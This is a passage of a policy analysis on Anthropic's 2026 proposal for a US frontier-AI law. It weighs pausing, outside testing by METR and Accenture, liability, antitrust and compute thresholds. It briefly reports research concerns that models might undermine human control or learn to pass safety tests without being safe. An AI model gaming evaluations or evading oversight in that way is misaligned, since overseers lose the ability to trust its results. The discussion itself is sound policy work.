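The sequel that Amodei published on November 30 turned the plan into an outline for a US law, and came with more restraint on Anthropic's side. According to Stanton, the law would have five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
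- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could then block a model's release, its training or its internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A much more capable new model could not help build later models until a waiting period had passed.
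- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The speed limit is meant to stop full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors, and those build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei said AI could not yet do this but might be able to soon. Labs already use AI for much of their programming, so a ban on any AI assistance is hard to imagine. The waiting period instead gives people time to examine a new model before it starts changing the next one.

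Anthropic had already adopted parts of this voluntarily:

| Measure | What Anthropic has done | What the law would require of every frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Begun working with them | Roughly employee-like access |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days, possibly longer later | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend |
| Slower progress | Put off one pretraining run by at least six weeks | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

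Nothing in the middle column is law, so Anthropic could reverse any of it. Amodei had compared the evaluators to banking supervisors, but Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks pay attention to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, which a private evaluator cannot. This criticism also supports Amodei's request, since only a law could supply the penalties. The power to block a model would also require a law.

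Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommended for the law. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to investors and pressure to keep up with rivals. Someone who accepts the four-step argument would expect this gap, because a lab can accept a longer wait if its rivals must wait too. But outsiders can't tell a lab that would gladly wait 90 days under a law from one that expects Congress never to pass that law.

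The restraint's effects were also small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay the full automation of AI research. His median was about two months for the 60-to-90-day wait, and about two weeks for the 14-day wait if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay, which made the headlines, would delay automation by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks that last figure is slightly too low, and all of them are very uncertain, but the training delay's effect would still be minor if it were several times larger.

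Anthropic is only a partial example of a lab that pauses and demands binding rules. Amodei rejects a halt and proposes pacing instead, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The delay covers one stage of one model's training, and he said that no safety incident had prompted it. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its security and safety work by January, it will extend the delay, which would make it a slightly stronger example.

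Two details of the proposed law fit poorly with the suspicion that Anthropic wants a moat. First, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Large companies often want the opposite, a federal law that preempts (overrides) state laws on the same matter, because one national rule is easier to follow than fifty. Second, a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. A firm seeking a favorable deal with regulators would normally ask for both preemption and protection from liability. However, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework it published in June, accepts preemption where the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

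### Whether the demand has to come with the pause

The four steps give a lab a reason to call for binding rules at some point, but they don't explain why it should do so on the day it pauses. In his June essay, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold and for government power to block the dangerous ones, more than five months before he announced Anthropic's training delay. The danger was as industry-wide in June as in November, so he had the same reason to call for rules then.

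Candour doesn't settle when a lab should demand binding rules either. A lab that has already said publicly that it wants them can pause without repeating the demand and hide nothing. When reporters ask, it can refer them to its earlier statement. A lab that has never given its view has more reason to do so when it announces the pause, because the public might not be listening at any other time.

A lab has practical reasons to demand binding rules when it pauses. A pause attracts attention, and a lab that stopped because of something it found has fresh evidence to show legislators. But rules first demanded on the day of the pause would come too late to hold competitors back while the lab waits. Congress can't pass a law in six weeks. The Democrats who promised to act on AI would not control Congress until January, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump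 administration to veto anything they passed. A lab that wanted the law to restrain its competitors during a pause would have to ask for the rules long before pausing, or pause for much longer than any lab has so far.

People outside the labs, who have no frontier model to protect, also want binding rules, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea as a moat. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's positions on state law and liability, although he considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. Karpf wants regulation to change the incentives in what he calls an outright race for market share and investors' cash. He doesn't want the industry to police itself, so he can support a law while objecting to Amodei writing it.

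Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, comes closest to combining a pause with a demand. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. The pause is part of the demand because it makes the offer believable. But this is mainly a plan for a country. A single lab can also make its sincerity more believable by pausing, but it has no authority to negotiate with China or to stop its American rivals.

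His reasoning also exposes a gap in Amodei's. If one lab's restraint leaves most of the danger in place, one country's restraint may do so too. When the July letter appeared, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would hold back just because American labs did, as The Next Web reported. Amodei's answer is to slow China down by blocking its access to advanced chips and American data centres, and by protecting the labs' secrets. Lifland doubts this would be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* also argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes need an authority that reaches beyond one group of allies. Anyone who accepts the four steps should therefore probably want more than a US law, though AI Futures Project's *How to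 pace the US frontier* suggests domestic rules may be a good place to start.

A lab can make enforceable commitments before such rules exist. In an online discussion of Anthropic's June statement on self-improving AI, *When AI builds itself*, one commenter summed up the company's position as "someone should probably stop us if they can stop everyone" and found it defensible. Another asked what Anthropic could do in the meantime, and suggested that anyone who gave the company $100 billion within a week should be able to sue it if it broke or changed its safety policy in the next five years. That isn't very practical, but a more modest contract of the same kind could bind a lab to its own pause while it asked the government to bind other developers.

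## The case for pausing and asking for nothing

Critics of Amodei's September essay argued that a lab afraid of its own models should stop building them without attaching conditions. David Sacks made this argument to Anthropic and OpenAI in a social media post on September 12, 2026, the day the essay came out. Sacks ran AI policy at the White House until March and now leads the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

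### What Sacks told the labs

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier, but he objected to what he thought they wanted in exchange. He said the easiest way to avoid superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) was "for you to agree not to build it", as Constantin (2026) quotes him in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

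*Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, quotes Sacks's post at length. Sacks told the labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to create an approval process "that supersedes product liability", the law that makes a company pay when its product hurts someone.

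He also denied that the labs wanted to slow down purely out of altruism. Each faced "massive product-liability exposure" if its models enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack, and models that behaved unpredictably already did worse in the market. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he wrote, it was "simply good business" to trade some raw power for reliability.

Sacks also made a moral argument in an interview, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* ("AI giants calling for a slowdown are bargaining with the US government"). He considered safety a company's basic duty and thought no company should use it to extract exemptions from antitrust law or liability. A carmaker that finds its brakes are failing recalls the cars without first asking Congress to restrain other carmakers. Similarly, a lab that thinks its next model may be dangerous already has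 enough reason not to train it.

Conservative writers took this up within two days. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) told the companies in its headline that they didn't need Washington's permission to slow down. The Free Beacon's editors sided with Sacks and warned that Americans "will not tolerate a phony". President Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, also left safety to the companies that weekend. But *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, wanted the federal government to take "a much bigger role".

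### How a request can weaken a pause

The charge of false altruism depends on what a lab loses by pausing. A pause is evidence of worry mainly because the lab gives something up, and a rule that binds competitors can return part of it. If competitors have to stop as well, the pausing lab loses no ground to them, and if some can't afford to comply, it may end up better off. A lab that expected this might pause without being worried at all. So once a lab asks for the rule, outsiders have a second explanation for the pause, which makes it weaker evidence that the lab is worried.

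How much a request adds to suspicion of the lab's motives depends on what the lab asks for and its chances of getting it. An antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown could protect a leading lab's position for as long as the slowdown lasted, whereas a duty to admit outside testers would protect it much less. The administration opposed an approval regime in September 2026, so a cynical lab had little reason to give up months of training in the hope of getting one. Sacks's opposition therefore made his own cynical explanation less likely, although a patient lab could have been hoping for an approval regime under the next president.

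Asking for rules after pausing is also different from making the pause conditional on them. A lab that has already stopped, and then says that others should stop too, has given something up whatever Congress does, while a lab that promises to slow down once the law binds everyone has given up nothing yet and may never have to.

Sacks's complaint about permission was fair to Amodei, who in September was mostly setting conditions, because the slowdown he wanted depended on other companies and governments. It was less fair to OpenAI, which had already paused some of its training in August without asking anyone. By the end of November it also fit Anthropic less well, because the company had delayed a training run even though Congress had passed nothing.

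Anthropic can't easily follow the advice to ask for nothing, because it has asked for regulation for years. Even if it paused without making a new request, its old ones would remain on record. To make the pause look unconditional, the company would have to withdraw them, which would mislead the public if it still believed in them.

The inference is even weaker when critics apply it to individuals. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the July petition, complained that some people assign ulterior motives to anyone who supports any AI regulation. He wrote that everyone he knew among the signers was sincere. He has evidence that outsiders lack, although sincere employees can work for a calculating company.

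### The antitrust waiver

Sacks's remark about a cartel refers to a real legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The standard example is a cartel, whose members agree to raise prices or produce less. Courts usually rule such agreements illegal without asking whether they did any good.

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to train more capable models for six months. Each normally wins customers by releasing a better model than the other, so the agreement would remove one of the main ways they compete. Customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for the old ones. A prosecutor could call this an agreement to limit output.

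The labs would answer that they had agreed for the sake of safety. A court might then examine the effects more closely, but the precedents are discouraging. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

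Agreements about research can be unlawful too. In 1969 the Justice Department sued four American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. Labs that lost a private antitrust suit over such an agreement could owe the plaintiffs three times their damages.

This explains why Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Congress could exempt a joint slowdown from antitrust law. It could also order every frontier lab to slow down, so the labs wouldn't need an agreement among themselves. According to Saunders, Congress had already written the antitrust bill that the labs asked for, but the AI-related bill due for a floor vote that week was about who pays for data centres' electricity infrastructure.

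Critics see a request for an antitrust exemption as a request for a cartel, because it would permit the conduct that antitrust law exists to stop, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a joint slowdown was for safety or for profit. Sacks said in an interview that Anthropic and OpenAI already formed a duopoly, leading everyone else in market share, revenue growth and model capability. If he is right, the worry is greater, because two firms can organise and police a cartel more easily than ten can.

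People who want more regulation also worry about this. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competitive pressure. One can therefore refuse the waiver and still want binding rules. Congress could also write a narrower exemption that expires after a fixed time and covers only agreements that a public agency has approved.

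None of this prevents a lab from acting alone, because Section 1 covers agreements. A lab can delay its own training, withhold a finished model or move its researchers to safety work. It can announce this and hope that competitors follow, which they can do if each decides for itself. Labs can also lobby Congress together. The legal risk begins when they agree on how fast to go. It may begin earlier, because publicly offering to stop if a named competitor stops comes close to inviting an agreement.

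Sacks's post doesn't make clear whether he wanted the two companies to agree with each other not to build superintelligence or to decide separately. Antitrust law may forbid such an agreement, and he rejected a waiver in the same post. Separate decisions would be lawful, but neither lab would have any assurance that the other would stop.

### Liability instead of approval

Sacks's alternative to an approval regime is to hold companies liable for the harm they cause. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows its own models better than a regulator would. A startup with a harmless model can release it without waiting for permission. Liability is also harder to turn into a moat than licensing, because a company pays when its product does damage rather than when it enters the market.

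He was right that an approval process can displace liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law suits over its safety. Amodei's November proposal would avoid this. As Mowshowitz quotes him, Amodei wants regulation "in addition to" existing liability and rejects the view that liability is enough. Mowshowitz agrees that it isn't, because "the incentives do not line up".

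A company can't pay more in damages than it has. The botnet that Amodei fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That could be several times the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in what the Associated Press reports was the largest initial public offering on record. Once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, any further harm costs its shareholders nothing, so they have no financial reason to prevent it. In the worst cases that AI researchers fear, nobody would be alive to sue.

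Liability also does little to penalize near misses. The Hugging Face break-in hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, as Amodei acknowledged, so a lawsuit over it would probably recover little. Yet he treated it as a warning of catastrophe. A regulator could act on such a warning before the damage happens, which a court mostly cannot do.

The same incident provides some evidence for Sacks. OpenAI paused part of its training within a month of disclosing the break-in, though no law required it to. Fear of lawsuits or of losing customers may have contributed, but so may fear of the model itself, and the pause alone doesn't show which did.

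From December 9, 2026, the EU will apply a stronger form of liability to standalone software. It will treat the software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person must prove a defect and the resulting harm but not that the maker was careless. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends. But the EU also regulates AI developers directly through its AI Act, and the new liability rules compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them.

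Amodei's version of liability is easier on the labs because they would pay damages only if they failed to take reasonable care. A lab that wanted to show good faith without binding anyone else could volunteer to meet the stricter European standard everywhere.

### Why a critic might prefer a silent lab

Sacks had reasons to recommend silence that were unrelated to making a pause credible. He thought the danger was exaggerated, and *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic." He had also built the administration's hands-off approach to AI, as Saunders notes, and an approval regime would undo it.

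Sacks was suspicious of Anthropic before the September essay. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he said in July that the company "doesn't want to have the competition". He was defending Chinese open-weight models, which he said American startups such as Cursor and Thinking Machines had built on. Sacks is a technology investor, and investors in startups generally gain when startups can build on free models.

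A lab that pauses and asks for nothing is ideal for someone with these views. The lab bears the whole cost, and legislators have no proposal to vote on. If the lab refuses to pause, he can say it was bluffing. He avoids regulation either way. This gives a lab reason to doubt that asking for nothing would win him over, though it doesn't make the inference about costs wrong.

Some of his allies didn't seem to want a pause. The Free Beacon's editors endorsed his advice to stop, then ended the editorial by hoping that technology leaders would "shut up and code". They feared that the United States would lose its lead over China by slowing down.

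On September 29 the White House hosted AI companies to mark an accord on superintelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord did not ignore safety, and Amodei later credited it with encouraging steps similar to embedded evaluators. But telling labs to press ahead suggests that the government did not want them to slow down on their own.

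The more serious objection is that a pause without demands leaves everyone else free to continue. Sacks's claim that the two companies are the frontier partly answers this. If it is true, two separate decisions to stop would halt the most advanced work without an agreement or a law.

This works only while their lead lasts. The American frontier labs are close together, and Amodei wrote in November that they were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped for half a year, Google or SpaceX might well become the frontier, and after a year or so a Chinese lab might. Yet Amodei thought alignment research needed an extra year or two. Sacks's advice therefore suits a lab that needs a few weeks to fix a particular problem much better than one that fears the whole direction of the technology.

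A lab that asks for nothing can still publish the evidence that led it to pause, and if that evidence is strong, it might persuade competitors to stop without any rule.

### What accepting the challenge would involve

A lab that took Sacks at his word would stop developing its most capable models and stop using them to build their successors. The pause would last long enough that the lab risked losing customers or falling behind its competitors. The lab would explain why it had paused and say which results from its own safety tests would allow work to resume. Resuming would not depend on what Congress or its competitors did.

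No lab on record has done all of this. OpenAI came closest with its August pause, but the general halt was brief, and within about three months the company published a proposal for shared standards.

Anthropic's delay covered only one training run, and Amodei announced it in an essay asking for a law. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley argued that Anthropic was doing more than delaying, because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. That move is harder to explain as a bid for favourable rules, since Anthropic loses those researchers' work on capabilities whether or not Congress acts. Sacks could still reply that customers pay more for reliable models.

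Anthropic could have made a bigger sacrifice by delaying its IPO, which would have required nobody's permission. Karpf, who unlike Sacks favours regulation, pointed out in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". A delay would not have made any model safer by itself, and some of the money raised may pay for safety work, but it would have shown that Anthropic was willing to put off a very large reward. The company went public on November 19. It will now have to answer to public shareholders if it ever pauses for longer, although as a public benefit corporation it can legally weigh its mission against their profits.

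## The case for asking only for outside testing

A lab could pause and ask only for independent testing of its own models, and perhaps of its competitors'. That would be more than Sacks advised and less than Amodei proposed. No lab on record has done exactly this. Anthropic comes closest, because it let in embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. By late September it had also reported slowing some of its reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). But Amodei offered the evaluators as the first step of a plan that went much further.

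### Why testing looks less like a moat

A testing scheme leaves everyone free to build, and the lab can submit to it before other labs do. It can't do the same with licensing until an agency exists to issue licenses. The outside testers may also report findings that embarrass the lab that invited them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has embarrassed Anthropic several times. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low. METR thought the report did not adequately support this rating, partly because Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

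Anthropic's August risk report also drew criticism. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic would have found less damaging publicity if it had only wanted to look careful.

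Even Trent, who thinks Anthropic's wider plan works like a moat, did not object to its call for outside testing. "Invite auditors into your own house", he wrote, noting that this was the only part of the plan that needed no permission from competitors or Beijing.

Some opponents of licensing in 2023 also wanted the labs to disclose more. That June, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that training was becoming too cheap for governments to police, and that licences would concentrate the market in a few companies. Later that month they called on AI companies to publish transparency reports, as social media companies do, about how people use their products and what harm follows. A transparency report is weaker than an audit because the company writes it. But Kapoor and Narayanan had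 no frontier model to protect, and their position shows that someone can reject licensing as a barrier to competition and still want more scrutiny of the labs.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

Testers outside a company can learn only a limited amount. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to reach a model. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, because that would have required more hard tasks. Such tests also show little about how a company trains or monitors its models.

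Amodei therefore wanted embedded evaluators to assess training processes as well as finished models, and to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun this work. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six people from the evaluator METR employee-like access, with no veto over published risk analysis") that the six evaluators have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

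Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from evaluators, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It explained that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and might leak something by accident. This is reasonable, since a model's architecture rarely matters to an assessment of its risks, and Anthropic can approve exceptions when it does.

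METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in certain predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. In return, METR may say publicly how much access it had and whether it thought a removal was justified. So far, Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access and weaker publishing rights.

The right to disclose removals soon mattered. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. For that assessment Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader power than the one in its October update. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its motive could be safety, commercial advantage or both. Readers know that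 most of the best evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's reading of it on trust.

Funding is the least settled part of outside testing. METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies, and Anthropic has discussed having nonprofit evaluators pay for some trial work themselves. The consulting firm Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models at Anthropic's expense. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which gives it a second reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In announcing the arrangement, Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026)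 reports that Anthropic has set itself a December 15 deadline to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

Amodei's banking precedent is a partial answer. Examiners work inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider. American national banks pay for their supervision through fees, so industry money does not by itself ruin an examiner's independence. But a bank can't pick its examiners, send them home or stop paying because it dislikes what they found. Anthropic chose METR and Accenture, and no law stops it from ending either arrangement.

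### What the White House accord commits companies to

Anthropic's update binds only Anthropic. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but asks less of them. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

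- **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- **An internal checking team.** Its members make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses whether the controls are working.
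- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and see that the company acts on them.

Under the accord, an outside auditor checks a company's controls, a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is not law, though Trump called it morally binding, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation but not a fine.

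The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so. The suspicion of a moat would then be better founded, because a ten-person startup would have to hire a checking team and recruit a board committee to comply.

### The complaint that Anthropic chose its own referee

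A lab that asks only for outside testing can avoid the charge of keeping competitors out, but only if people trust the testers. Constantin reported that in September Sacks questioned METR's independence, and Trent accused Anthropic of wanting to own the referee. Gyges (2026) made the most detailed attack in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered the question with a flat no.

Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside from an audit. METR also accepts free tokens (the units of usage that AI companies sell), which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars.

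The rest of the financial argument is more indirect. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient had funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and METR's recent funding includes $10 million from that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

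Under the standard in Anthropic's October update, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of cash fits that standard, though the free tokens it receives weaken the fit. Accenture fits less well because Anthropic is paying for its work. The standard doesn't cover friendship, the tie that METR itself disclosed.

METR's published criticism is better evidence of its independence than any definition. If METR were only doing its friends at Anthropic a favour, it would probably not have pointed out that they had miscounted a survey. But in all three reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning and then agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what METR would do, or how Anthropic would treat METR, if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

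Gyges's strongest objection concerns that situation, because Anthropic can withdraw the access it has given. According to Trent, the company already abandoned a voluntary commitment in February, when it dropped a promise to pause from its safety policy, arguing that less careful labs would take the lead if it slowed down alone. The METR team works under an enforceable contract, but 春夏冬 mentions this as a protection for Anthropic's secrets, not for METR's access. A lab could answer the objection by signing a contract that kept the evaluators in place for several years, whatever they published.

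Outside evaluators are also scarce. Gyges writes that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models. Putting six people in each of the four leading American labs would require 24 evaluators. So if a lab asked for its competitors to face the same scrutiny, somebody would have to train many more evaluators first.

### When testing turns into licensing

Testing becomes a barrier to competition when it is compulsory, expensive or a condition of release, and it is most like licensing when it is all three.

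| Rule | After a bad result | Burden on a startup |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The tester may publish it | None, unless customers come to expect a test |
| Compulsory testing, no pass mark | Officials learn of it, and perhaps the public | Fees and staff time |
| Compulsory testing before release, no pass mark | The developer may still release the model | Fees, staff time and a wait for a tester |
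| Compulsory testing with a pass mark before release | The developer may not release the model | All of the above, and possibly the loss of its product |

The last rule is a form of licensing, since a developer needs approval before it can release a model. The third rule could have nearly the same effect if testers were scarce. A large lab with evaluators already in place would get its results quickly, while a startup that nobody had refused permission might still wait months for testing.

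The cost could also be high. Anthropic's planned spending with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, and Trent thinks a single $100 million training run would kill a startup. No law would require testing on Anthropic's scale from a small firm, but even a modest review takes time. When the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February report, it received 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. A small firm might have to take its best engineers off their work to do the same.

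Public funding would remove much of this problem, because the startup would no longer pay the fees. This is a point in Anthropic's favour, since a company that wanted testing to exclude competitors would have no reason to ask the government to pay for it. Open-weight developers might even have an advantage. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, EconoTimes reported, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. She also warned that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. A pass mark would be unfair to everyone until the methods were consistent.

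Anthropic has moved well down this table. It began with voluntary evaluators, but Amodei's November outline for a law included testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block models. Critics can therefore treat its voluntary testing as a first step toward something closer to licensing, and a lab that had never asked for more than voluntary testing would be easier to believe.

### The cost of asking for so little

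An evaluator can discover that a model is dangerous and still have no power to make anyone act on it. If METR found a serious problem at Anthropic, Anthropic could fix it or carry on, and its competitors would be as free to build the same thing as they would be after a silent pause.

A published warning might drive customers away and alert competitors to a danger they had missed. A company that ignored the warning and then caused harm would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. But these effects depend on testers recognising danger, and Cotra doubts that they reliably can. She describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent "to put it generously". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may only have taught models to do well on the tests. She values outside evaluators but thinks talk of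 "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

A report that finds low risk could give false comfort, especially to a lab deciding when to end a pause. METR attributed the low risk in the August report mostly to the models' limited abilities. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and a pausing lab is worried about its next model.

Embedded evaluators are better placed to check the pause itself than outsiders, who have to guess. With access to training systems and internal discussions, they could say whether a lab had really stopped, what it had found beforehand, and whether it had merely run short of computing power. The lab would not need a law or its competitors' cooperation. It would only have to let the evaluators publish their findings.

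Asking only for outside testing also invites the opposite accusation to the moat charge. Gyges thinks Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks like an attempt to evade real oversight, because a company can opt out of such an arrangement but not out of regulation. That's hard to believe of Anthropic, which supports binding rules, but it would be easier to believe of a lab that asked only for testing.

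## Whom the proposed rules would bind, and who writes them

A lab that asks for more than testing has to back a particular law, and anyone can check whether that law would keep competitors out. The laws already passed mostly spare small developers, which counts against the suspicion that labs want rules as a moat. The federal text that Anthropic circulated in the autumn of 2026 is harder to defend, though its worst features would protect Anthropic from the government more than from competitors.

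### Three laws and whom they cover

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. It doesn't need permission to train or release the model, but the Commission can order it off the market afterwards. Low revenue doesn't exempt a small company, but the company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used.

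California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers that train a model above the threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework and report on their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller companies that train such a model mainly have to publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents, and they don't face the law's fines for breaking these rules.

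New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law. The legislature had wanted to cover developers that spent more than $100 million on computation, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced that threshold with California's $500 million revenue test.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
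| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

None of these laws requires a licence. Licensing would add a wait, which could easily cost more than the paperwork. A startup that spends $3 million a month on staff and chips would lose $9 million during a three-month wait, whether or not it got its licence.

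The EU's law is the hardest of the three on small companies. Its maximum fine is never less than €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for a firm with €100 million in sales but a trivial share for a leading lab. The two American laws avoid this problem, but a lab that had raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing would escape their heaviest duties, however dangerous its model.

Critics accused Anthropic of regulatory capture over SB 53, which it had endorsed. In October 2025, about two weeks after the bill became law, Sacks, who was still at the White House, wrote that the company was running a capture strategy based on fear-mongering. He also blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Amodei replied that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He was right about nearly all startups, because hardly any could afford to train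 a model above the law's compute threshold, but a smaller developer that did so would still have some duties.

A better criticism of SB 53 is that it required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals in general, which he thinks would oblige the whole industry to adopt practices Anthropic already has. A law like that could give Anthropic a small advantage over large competitors that had been less careful, but it would do little to keep out a ten-person startup.

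### What it costs to cross a compute threshold

Whether a compute threshold catches small companies depends on how much it costs to train a model that reaches it. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where tokens are the fragments of text in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to calculate how that parameter should change.

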